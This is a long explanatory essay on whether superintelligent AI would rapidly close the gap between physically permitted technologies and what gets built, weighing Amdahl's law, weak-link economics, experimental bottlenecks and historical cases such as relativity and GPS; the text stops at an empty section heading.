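# Whether superintelligent AI would close the gap between what physics allows and what gets built

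## The gap between what physics allows and what has been built, and the claim that AI would close it

A *physically permitted technology* is a device that breaks no known law of physics, whether or not anyone can make it. Engineers have built only some of these devices. Jet aircraft were physically permitted in the Bronze Age, but nobody knew how to make them. The same is true today of several proposed machines that work in theory. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect AI to change this within years, because they think the main thing missing is skilled minds, which AI could supply in almost any quantity. Others answer that experiments, factories and slow physical processes would determine the pace of progress, however good the thinking became.

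Three technologies come up again and again in this debate.

- **Molecular nanotechnology** would make products by *atomically precise manufacturing*, which means placing or bonding atoms and molecules at chosen positions. In the version that the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes the field, describes, tiny machines in a vacuum would position reactive fragments of molecules to build objects with dense networks of strong bonds.
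- **A Dyson sphere, or Dyson swarm,** is a structure that encloses a star, usually pictured as a vast number of separate solar collectors in orbit. Together the collectors would catch most of the star's light, which for the Sun comes to roughly twenty trillion times the power humanity now uses.
- **Computers near the thermodynamic limit** would spend on each operation close to the least energy that physics allows. For erasing one bit of information at room temperature that minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and today's chips use far more.

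### Possible, designed, and thought of by a machine

Calling a technology "physically permitted" rules out perpetual-motion machines but little else that an engineer would be tempted to design. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) uses nearly the same standard, calling a technology possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. He allows that a possible technology might be so hard to develop that even an endless effort would never produce it. An arrangement of atoms can be stable in a simulation even if there is no workable way to get to it from existing tools.

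*Exploratory engineering* is the practice of working out from known physics what devices could do before anyone can build them. The engineer K. Eric Drexler, who popularized molecular nanotechnology, also called it "theoretical applied science". Its methods are computer simulation and derivation from established laws. Bostrom considers it arguably the best way to judge whether an imagined technology is feasible, though he adds that it will not always give a clear yes or no.

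*Superintelligence* means AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is close to Bostrom's definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). The word covers several advantages. A system may have better *quality* of thought and find ideas that the best human experts would miss. It may think the same thoughts at greater *speed*. Or it may exist in a large *number of copies*, since a company that has trained one AI researcher can run as many as its computers will hold.

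A mind that runs a hundred times faster than a human does a century of thinking in a year. A hundred copies at human speed do the same total amount of thinking in that year, but they get as far only if the work can be split into parts and done in parallel. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out that an AI company can choose whether to spend extra computing power on more AI researchers, smarter ones, or longer reasoning by each.

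Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put quality before volume and speed. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), under the heading *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, they argue that once a computer can solve a problem at all, it can soon do so quickly and in volume. This is a fair description of chess, but it is less obviously true of problems that require someone to handle physical materials.

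### From Drexler's designs to Cotra's forecast

An early version of the claim appears in Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler expected engineers to develop *assemblers*, molecular machines that could put atoms together to order. He argued that designers could use known physics to design molecular machines before any tool existed that could make them. He expected AI systems to do a growing share of this design work, far faster than people. Finished designs would then be ready when the first assemblers worked, so the new products would arrive abruptly.

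In this argument, AI shortens the design stage. Someone must still get the first assembler to work, and having many designs for later machines does little to help with that.

Drexler also stated the general idea as two laws, recorded in Edge's *Drexler's Law*. The first is that physical technology evolves toward the limits set by physical law, and the second is that technology close to those limits must build with atomic precision. Neither law specifies a rate. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson agrees that physical law allows full nanotech manufacturing, with productive capacities many orders of magnitude beyond today's, and thinks Drexler is probably right about several of its effects "eventually". He objects to Drexler's social reasoning.

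Bostrom makes the idea explicit in his *technological completion conjecture*. He proposes that if scientific and technological work does not effectively stop, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He gives two reasons to expect this even of technologies that nobody prioritizes. A capability may arrive by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

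Bostrom describes how the conjecture could be false. Some capability might depend on a technology that is too difficult ever to develop, or on one that people could develop but never do, even though research continues elsewhere. The conjecture is also about capabilities, which makes it weaker than a claim that particular devices will be built. A civilisation that gets all the energy it wants from fusion has all or most of the capability that a Dyson swarm would provide, and may never build one.

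In later work Bostrom named the end state *technological maturity*, which a civilisation reaches when its productivity and its control over nature are close to the maximum feasible. Neither the conjecture nor this definition sets a time limit, so a civilisation that took a million years to get there would satisfy both.

Bostrom discussed AI's effect on technology separately, in *When machines outsmart humans* (2003), whose abstract predicts that AI would probably speed up progress in other fields but doesn't say by how much. Later writers gave numbers. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) opens with a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. She argued that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would invent technologies radically faster than humans could, including their own more powerful successors.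 She expected that "a year or two into this process" they would likely develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". Her argument relies on both the quality of the agents and the number of copies.

Cotra described the path in more detail in a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. She expects AI to beat every human expert at remote computer work, probably in the early 2030s. Perhaps one or two years later, such AI could control enough machinery to run chip factories, repair them and gather the raw materials. She called her uncertainty about how hard this would be "pretty wide". The interval is about the same as in the forecast that Epoch quotes, but automating existing industry is a much smaller achievement than building a spacecraft that travels near the speed of light.

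In January 2026, Cotra described in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence an AI population that needs no humans to sustain it and grows until it meets hard physical limits, perhaps eventually running on microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours. She doubts that physical bottlenecks would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the AI is capable enough. That judgement is about how quickly companies would install technology that already works, and it leaves open how long the AI would need to invent the microscopic machines.

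### Two steps, and the neglected one

JS Denain and Anson Ho wrote the Epoch essay, which gives their own views and not those of Epoch, a research institute that studies trends in AI. They split the claim into two steps. In the first, AI takes over AI research, and AI systems quickly become vastly better than human experts. In the second, enough of these systems build the science-fiction technologies within a couple of years.

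The first step has had plenty of attention. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that automated research could compress a decade of progress in AI algorithms into less than a year. He considered the obvious obstacles, including limited computing power for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and thought none was enough to stop it. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the efficiency of running a model of given ability was improving about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these mean the number of AI workers could grow 25-fold a year, whereas human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. Denain and Ho, who have worked on the question, find the first step quite plausible.

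Someone can grant all of that and still doubt the second step, which assumes that a shortage of very capable workers is the main thing preventing humanity from building a Dyson sphere. Denain and Ho object that the time it takes to build something depends on how hard it is to build, and a nuclear weapon is presumably harder to build than an axe. People have thought at length about how capable AIs might become, but hardly at all about how hard it would be to build the particular things they are supposed to make.

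The forum post *The future will be weirder than that* supposes that humanity would work out molecular nanotechnology and self-replicating probes within 500 years, and that superhuman AI would make this a hundred times faster, so the technologies would arrive in about five years. The 500-year figure gets less attention than the speed-up but affects the result equally, and the post gives no derivation for it. The calculation also assumes that every part of the work, including tests and construction, goes a hundred times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress in under a decade, which is close to the tenfold acceleration that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects for biology. At ten times the usual pace, 500 years of work would take fifty.

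### Epoch's method for estimating a date

Denain and Ho propose that some researchers take technologies one at a time, in three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely. Their example is a self-replicating interstellar probe, a machine that lands in a new star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State assumptions about the AI. One might assume systems that can replace any remote worker and that each need a single H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, to run. One might also fix their number, their speed and the machinery they control.
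3. Estimate how long this AI would need to develop the technology, or what resources it would use.

The researcher then varies the assumptions and sees how the answer changes. Existing work does only part of this. Forecasts of economic growth are little help in predicting particular devices, since an economy could grow a hundredfold without anyone learning to upload a brain. Biological comparisons, such as fruit fly populations that double in days, show that physical things can multiply fast, but not whether an AI's factories could. Exploratory engineering comes closest. For instance, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg combined a probe design from the 1980s with a procedure for taking planets apart, and argued that humanity could within decades launch a project to colonise the reachable universe. Such studies usually lack an explicit assumption about AI. Denain and Ho know of one public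 exception, Damon Binder's work on how fast a solar power system could double with abundant robot labour.

Does exploratory engineering work at all? Their best case is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one first reached space. Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for a rocket's motion, which in modern notation is

Δv = vₑ ln(m₀ / m₁)

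where Δv is the speed the rocket gains, vₑ the speed at which exhaust leaves it, m₀ its mass with fuel and m₁ its mass once the fuel is gone. Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres per second, leaving aside air resistance and the losses from climbing against gravity. Hydrogen and oxygen give an exhaust speed of roughly 4.4 kilometres per second, so the fuelled rocket must weigh about 13 times as much as the empty one. That is difficult but conceivable. With a quarter of that exhaust speed the ratio rises to its fourth power, about 26,000, and no one can build such a rocket. Tsiolkovsky could therefore conclude that liquid fuels would do and gunpowder would not, without building anything.

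The other case is satellites for worldwide communication, an idea the writer Arthur C. Clarke had about 19 years before it was put into practice. Three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay radio, television and telephone signals to nearly the whole globe.

Denain and Ho admit that they selected these examples to illustrate their point, and that the record might look far less favorable if one could see all the failed attempts. Two successes cannot give a success rate without a count of the failures. They also argue, correctly, that it is easier to show a plausible route to a technology than to say when it will exist, but the third step of their procedure requires a time estimate. Tsiolkovsky's equation identified the right fuel but gave no indication of the 41-year delay. One would need to know how much of that delay was spent thinking, which AI might have shortened,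 and how much was spent building engines and watching them fail.

Denain and Ho respond to the objection that nobody can model a mind far above the human level by arguing that nobody has to. If a billion AIs, each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually everything, could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion smarter ones surely could too. But if the expert-level AIs would probably fail, smarter ones might still succeed, and the dispute narrows to how much the extra intelligence would help.

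### Whether, how fast, and which

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing whether the gap will close with how fast it will close. Bostrom's conjecture is about the first question, so a person can accept it and still expect to wait for centuries. Cotra's forecast is about the second.

In the 2026 debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, both accept that AI could lead to tiny self-replicating machines, but they disagree about when. Lee grants that enough smart AI would probably "figure something out" even about these, but he thinks it plausible that this would take a new paradigm and decades of development. Cotra said they disagreed about how quickly systems far more intelligent than top humans could discover radically new technology. Any such forecast also needs a starting point, because "a year or two" after AI takes over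 research is different from a year or two after AI runs its own factories.

Even if AI sped up research in general, it would remain an open question which technologies it would bring close to their physical limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest acceleration where reasoning or simulation is enough to make progress, as in mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. By contrast, in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a whole range of technologies close to their physical limits, including molecular machines and the use of stars for energy. But these two technologies face different obstacles. A molecular machine needs almost no material but requires a degree of control over atoms that nobody has, while a Dyson swarm, which would capture a star's energy,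 could consist of fairly ordinary solar collectors but would need a planet's worth of them.

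## How much progress speeds up when only the thinking gets faster

If AI speeds up only the thinking in a research project, the experiments and construction take as long as before, so the whole project speeds up much less than the thinking does. Computer designers have faced the same problem since the 1960s, and their formula for it also applies to research.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes a time T, and thinking fills a share p of it. The thinking then takes pT. The other work, such as building equipment and waiting for results, takes (1 − p)T. If AI makes the thinking s times faster, the project takes

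(1 − p)T + pT/s

The speedup is the old duration divided by the new one, and T cancels out:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, a computer architect who argued in 1967 that extra processors would help less than people hoped, because part of a program has to run in sequence.

Suppose a ten-year project consists of six years of thinking and four years of experiments and construction, so p, the fraction of time spent thinking, is 0.6. If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the six years shrink to about two days, but the project still takes about four years, a speedup of about 2.5. Thinking only ten times faster would give a speedup of 2.2, so most of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase. Even with infinitely fast thinking, the speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 2.5 here. A hundredfold speedup would require thinking to take up at least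 99 per cent of the original time.

In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the biologist Ran Blekhman supposes that reading the literature and coming up with hypotheses take 5 per cent of a project's time. Making both a hundred times faster would then save less than 5 per cent of the time. This value of p is an illustration, and it leaves out the thinking that goes into designing experiments and interpreting data, which AI could also do. But p should include only the time when the project is waiting for someone to think. If a biologist plans the next experiment while the cells for this one grow, faster planning saves no time.

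The law applies to faster thinking and to extra copies that can share the thinking. Better thinking can also shorten the other four years, because a better idea may make an experiment unnecessary.

### Weak links

Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones start from an observation William Baumol made in 1967. When an industry such as farming becomes much more productive, its share of the economy often falls, and industries that improve slowly make up more of it. Growth may therefore depend less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

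Charles Jones, who teaches at Stanford, calls these essential tasks weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desktop computers than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Somebody still has to decide what to compute. Jones also points out, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), that US income per person kept growing at about 2 per cent a year through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. That steady growth is weaker evidence about an AI that could do nearly all the research itself, because none of those inventions could.

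How much a weak link matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. At σ = 0 the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Let c be thinking's share of total cost today. Suppose the supply of thinking grows by a factor A while the slow input, such as experiments, stays the same. In the standard model, output then grows by a factor of

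(c·A^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − c)^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is below 1, the term with A shrinks towards zero as A grows. What remains is a ceiling, which Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) derive in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*:

(1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and the ceiling is the same as in Amdahl's law. For other values the result can be very different. Here thinking again has a share of 0.6:

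| σ | Gain from 1,000 times more thinking | Gain from unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 16 |
| 1 | 63 | no limit |
| 2 | 375 | no limit |

The same AI could make the work 50% faster or several hundred times faster, depending on whether thinking can replace the slow input.

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3. They cite a review by Gechert and colleagues that puts the average estimate at 0.3, though Oberfield and Raval found 0.5 to 0.7. They also point out that computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3 per cent at the end of the 1990s to 3.0 per cent, even though computing power grew enormously, which is what a value below 1 predicts. But the published estimates measure how well machines replace workers in ordinary industries, not how well thinking replaces a laboratory test, which probably differs between chemistry and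 astronomy. The estimates also come from fairly modest changes, and a thousandfold change could use up the easy substitutions and leave a lower σ.

Jones and Tonetti take cognitive work to be a third of US GDP. Unlimited automation of all of it would raise output by just under a fifth if σ = 0.3, and would more than triple output if σ = 0.75. If 5 per cent of tasks could never be automated, perfect machines for the other 95 per cent would raise output about 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

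Their forecasts depend just as much on how fast machines improve. If machines improve at their historical pace, incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent above the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to come earlier and so predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously they take weak links.

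Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, built a similar model of research itself in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In his model, a small improvement in machine intelligence speeds up progress in proportion to the machines' share of research spending. If machines account for 20 per cent of the budget, making them 10 per cent better speeds up progress by about 2 per cent. As they improve further, their share of the budget falls, so each new improvement speeds up progress less.

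The model also lets a laboratory shift its spending between tasks. Suppose people do all the work at first, and then perfect machines take over half of the tasks at almost no cost. The laboratory can then spend its whole budget on the other half. By his formula, research goes twice as fast if the tasks are useful only in fixed proportions, and four times as fast at σ = 0.5. This helps wherever money buys more of the slow input, such as a second technician, but money can't make a two-year durability test finish in one year.

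All these models treat work as a list of separate tasks, which may be too simple. The Stanford economist Phil Trammell gave Epoch AI the example of a colleague who has to write an email and then discuss it on a call. An AI could write the email, but the colleague would have to learn its wording before the call, so it is quicker to write it herself. Automating the email saves no time until AI can also handle the call. If much research is like this, the benefits of AI would arrive later and more suddenly than the models predict.

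### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what powerful AI could achieve if all went well. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs in millions of copies, and works 10 to 100 times faster than people, so his argument relies on quality, number and speed together. He rejects both the idea that such AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

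Amodei proposes to ask about the *marginal returns to intelligence*, meaning how much a bit more intelligence helps with a given task, and how soon. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He guesses that five things could hold back a very intelligent system in the same way:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a certain rate, and many experiments have to build on earlier ones.
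- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even an enormous increase in computing power lets a forecaster see only slightly further ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, clinical trial rules and habits.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy for erasing a bit.

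He expects all of these limits except the physical laws to loosen over time. For example, an AI short of accelerator data could help build a bigger accelerator. He also expects AI to improve itself, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine, because the same factors would still limit what the smarter AI could do.

Amodei guesses that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in just 5 to 10 years. He believes that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. He cites the gene-editing method CRISPR, which uses part of a bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about that part since the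 1980s, but nobody turned it into a general tool for another 25 years.

The CRISPR example is less clear than it looks. Biologists noticed the repeated DNA sequences in the 1980s, but an experiment first showed in 2007 that they protect bacteria from viruses. Better thinking might have prompted that experiment sooner, but someone still had to do it. By Amdahl's law, the estimate of a tenfold speedup also assumes that the work AI cannot shorten fills at most a tenth of the time biology now takes.

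Amodei is open to getting 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of getting 100 years in one, even though the average rate would be no higher. His reason is that experiments and hardware need a certain number of rounds, and each round takes time. More copies of the AI can run more projects at once, but they don't shorten each round. He also thinks mind uploading, which means copying a human brain into software, is almost certainly possible in principle, but he doubts that powerful AI would achieve it within ten years.

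In January 2026 Amodei published a sequel about risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which keeps the 2024 definition of powerful AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he finds it deeply unclear whether society's institutions are mature enough to handle such power.

### Institutions and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think institutions would also slow the technology down. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that turning AI methods into products and spreading those products through society will take decades, even if the methods themselves improve arbitrarily fast.

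Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from installing electric motors until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Working out these changes took trial and error in many industries.

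Developing a product can be just as slow. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, but it took more than two decades. Better software let the cars drive in harder conditions, where they collected better data. They had to learn on real roads, and safety limited how much developers could expand each round of testing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress wherever errors have serious consequences and simulation is difficult. They add that societies will not, and should not, allow a rapid increase in experiments on people.

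For a first molecular assembler or Dyson swarm, the cars are a better comparison than the electric factories. Someone building one doesn't have to wait for millions of firms to reorganise, but they must test it, and a failed test may be expensive or dangerous. They may also need permits and land.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The electricity example comes from organisations that people ran and had to change. A company that AI ran from the start would have no old layout or habits to get rid of, although it would still need customers and permission to build. Narayanan and Kapoor have since maintained, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that their case holds even for AI that improves itself, because benefits and risks arise only when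 someone deploys it. This is a good reason to expect delays while people control deployment, but it is less convincing if AI also runs the laboratories and factories.

### Attacking the slowest step

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept the arithmetic of Amdahl's law but think it misleads people. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they describe a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. Replacing the horse with a car ten times faster cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, which makes it only 2.5 times faster overall. But they argue that a very capable AI would look for the slowest remaining step and find a way to shorten it, for instance by running tests in parallel, building faster instruments, or realising that old data already contain the answer. Finding such shortcuts depends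 mainly on how well the AI thinks, though thinking faster makes the search easier.

If AI makes the thinking in the ten-year project 1,000 times faster and also finds ways to do the experiments and construction r times faster, the project takes 6/1,000 + 4/r years. That is about two years if r is 2 and about one year if r is 4. Making the whole project 100 times faster would require cutting the four years of experiments and construction to about 34 days. Once thinking is this fast, the project's length depends almost entirely on r.

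Better ideas can sometimes shorten a test directly. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. As a rule, a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. The first mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

Reordering the work also helps. Two tests of two years each take four years in sequence, but only two if they can run together. If the second depends on the result of the first, a planner can still run them together by preparing a version of the second for every likely result. With ten likely results per test, that means ten versions of the second test and a hundred of the third. This is practical for a short chain of inexpensive tests but soon becomes impossible as the chain grows.

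Yudkowsky and Soares point to the Human Genome Project, which planners expected to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and better methods and equipment let researchers map most of the genome in the last two years. So people do overcome bottlenecks, but the project still finished only 13 per cent ahead of schedule, and the fast phase came after eleven years of other work. Whether AI could have skipped most of those years depends on how much of the time went on working out the methods rather than building and testing the machines.

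Past experience may also make a bottleneck seem harder to overcome than it is. Trammell notes that adding more engineers can't produce unlimited improvements to an assembly line in five minutes, partly because human brains exchange information slowly and large teams are hard to coordinate. A single larger AI system might not have this problem. If so, a model in which these human limits are permanent would be too pessimistic.

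For AI to shrink the slow part of a project by a large factor, most of the following would have to be true of the technology in question:

- Reasoning, simulation and existing data can settle most of the questions that engineers now answer by testing.
- Laboratories have enough equipment to run the remaining tests side by side.
- Few steps have to follow one another, and none of them involves a long physical process such as growth or wear.
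- AI can quickly learn the practical skills that experts have never written down.
- Factories can make the product reliably without years of practice.
- Delays in building the first plant come mainly from bad planning, and less from problems that nobody could have foreseen.
- AI can build better tools quickly, since a new instrument that takes three years to make is little help with a four-year programme of tests.

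A single step that can't be sped up can limit how much faster a whole project gets. If a ten-year project has to end with a one-year test that nobody can shorten or skip, the project can be sped up by less than ten times, however fast everything else becomes.

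## How far reasoning and simulation can replace experiments

Whether better thinking can make a test unnecessary depends on why engineers want to run it. They have three main reasons:

- **Nobody knows some fact.** No theory predicts the mass of the electron, for example, so physicists had to measure it.
- **Physicists know the laws, but the calculation costs too much.** Quantum mechanics in principle determines how strong a new alloy will be. In practice it is often quicker to make some and pull on it.
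- **Someone has built an object and needs to check that it matches the design.** The drawing of a mirror can be perfect and the mirror itself still have the wrong shape.

Intelligence helps most with calculations that need a lot of computing power. It can also reduce the number of measurements needed to discover a fact, though not to zero. It helps least with checking finished objects.

### Getting more out of each test

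On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare computer programs with space probes. Programmers can test a change in seconds, so they try things and fix whatever breaks. Nobody can easily repair a probe after launch, so its engineers think for much longer beforehand, and they fit it with general instruments that can run experiments they haven't thought of yet. People already think more when tests are slow or difficult, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to go much further, because it would think so fast that any test would seem slow.

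One of their suggestions is to run many tests at once and untangle the results afterwards. Suppose that one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium. Instead of testing them one by one, a chemist could give each compound a ten-digit binary number and mix ten pools. The first pool contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. The pools that kill the bacterium show which digits of the active compound's number are 1, and the remaining digits are 0, so ten tests identify it instead of up to 1,000. This works if only one compound is active and the others don't interfere with it. Otherwise, the results take more thought to interpret.

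Another suggestion is to replace a slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. If a quick test is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority result of fifteen such tests is right 99.6 per cent of the time, provided their errors are independent. Tests that share a flaw would tend to give the same wrong answer.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine ordering a single bacterium that carries the genes for every drug to be tested, so the laboratory has to fill only one order. That could save a lot of time, but designing such a bacterium would probably take experiments too.

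### The falling apple

Yudkowsky's boldest claim is that old data often contain the answer. His 2008 story *That Alien Message* is set in a world where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second for about a month and a half. The bits form a picture from another universe, and a new picture arrives every ten years. By the third picture, people have worked out much of that universe's physics.

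Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He adds that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. His argument relies on an enormous amount of thought as well as its quality, since a whole civilisation spends ten years on each picture.

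He concedes that one bit of data can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Singling out one of a million equally likely theories therefore takes at least 20 bits, which a webcam delivers in far less than a second. But a bit is useful only if it would probably have been different under another theory.

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, thinks the argument fails here. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. Someone who sees only falling apples has no reason to think that masses attract each other, and could equally conclude that the ground pulls on everything or that the room is accelerating upwards. Henry Cavendish had to build a special balance with heavy lead balls and shield it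 from the wind to measure the attraction between two objects.

The difference between Newton's theory and Einstein's is even harder to see. Near the Earth's surface it is less than one part in a billion, or less than a nanometre over a fall of one metre, while a single pixel in a webcam picture covers about a millimetre. A good mathematician could invent the equations of general relativity without any data, so Yudkowsky may be right that a superintelligence would think of them. But an engineer needs to know which theory is true, and the video can't show that. Even in the story, people later read the aliens' physics papers and learn from their experiments.

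### What Einstein had to work with

In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares make a more modest argument from the same theory. They say that Einstein needed very little data, and that careful thinkers could tell he was right before astronomers tested the theory against new observations in 1919.

The history partly supports them. *Secret Clocks* (Kaiser, 2026), a history of relativity and satellite navigation, explains that Einstein and his colleagues deduced the effects of motion and gravity on clocks from general principles rather than from observations. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) makes a similar point about general relativity as a whole, noting that Newton's theory was not in trouble when Einstein set out to replace it.

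But Einstein needed little new data because he had so much from other people. Experimenters had shown to one part in a billion that all objects fall equally fast. Others had failed to find any change in the speed of light as the Earth moves. James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the equations of electromagnetism, and Bernhard Riemann the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers had followed the planets through telescopes for centuries and had found that Mercury's orbit rotates about 43 arcseconds (0.012 degrees) per century faster than Newton's theory predicts.

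Even this number fit more than one theory. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet, later named Vulcan, was the cause, and observers searched for it for decades. In 1898 a German schoolteacher, Paul Gerber, derived the right figure from a theory of gravity that was wrong. Einstein had a draft theory in 1913 that accounted for only 18 of the 43 arcseconds. Janssen and Renn (2021) report in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* that he kept quiet about this and went on working on the draft, a choice they consider perfectly rational. In November 1915 his final theory accounted for all 43.

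The two years in between are good evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares, because a better thinker could have avoided the delay without any new measurement. Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had almost found the right equations by 1913, but Zahavy explains that they rejected them because they wrongly believed that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) adds that Einstein's method of calculating Mercury's orbit in 1915 was virtually the same as in 1913.

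The wait for the eclipse is less helpful to their case. Yudkowsky and Soares write that general relativity took eight years to test and that this blocked no real progress. The test came three and a half years after Einstein finished the theory. The eight-year figure counts from 1911, when he first predicted how far the Sun's gravity would bend starlight, and that prediction was half the correct value. An expedition set out to test it in 1914, but the First World War stopped the work. Had it succeeded, it would have shown Einstein that his theory at the time was wrong a year before he found out by reasoning.

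They also suggest that a cleverer civilisation could have found a quicker test, such as comparing clocks on satellites, but neither satellites nor atomic clocks existed in 1915. The first widely accepted measurement of gravity's effect on the frequency of light came in 1959–60, in a 22-metre tower at Harvard, using a technique from nuclear physics that was then new. A quicker test would first have required years of work on instruments.

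Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, proposed in February 2026 to train a language model only on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity. Others have tried something similar, as 张 (2026) describes in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* for China's *Science and Technology Daily*. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model only on texts from before 1900. It mostly failed, but when given the results of an experiment on light, it once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. Zahavy argues that language models can work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but can't make the leap to the assumptions themselves. The failures of historical models are weak evidence for this, because there is so little old text to train them on. In *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), even the largest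 models recalled only a modest fraction of the events from before their cut-off dates.

### Designing for more than one answer

A designer who can't tell which theory is true may be able to build something that works either way. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of GPS satellites, which they say had two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't.

Relativity predicted that clocks in orbit would run about 445 trillionths faster than clocks on the ground. Kaiser puts the resulting position error at more than eleven kilometres per day. Some of the people involved doubted the prediction, so engineers gave the first GPS satellite, launched in June 1977, a switch that could turn the correction on and off, according to AIP's *Article spotlight* (2026). They ran the clock without the correction for about 20 days to measure its rate. It was fast by 442.5 trillionths, according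 to *Relativistic Effects on Satellite Clocks*, and they turned the correction on.

So the engineers still ran the test, but at a point where a bad result would do almost no harm, which saved them from launching a second satellite. Robot developers get a similar advantage from simulation. They train a control program on thousands of simulated robots with different weights and amounts of friction, so that it will probably also work on the real one. In both cases the designers knew in advance which quantities were uncertain and roughly how far off they could be, and a switch would not have helped with a problem that nobody had thought of.

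### What a simulation costs

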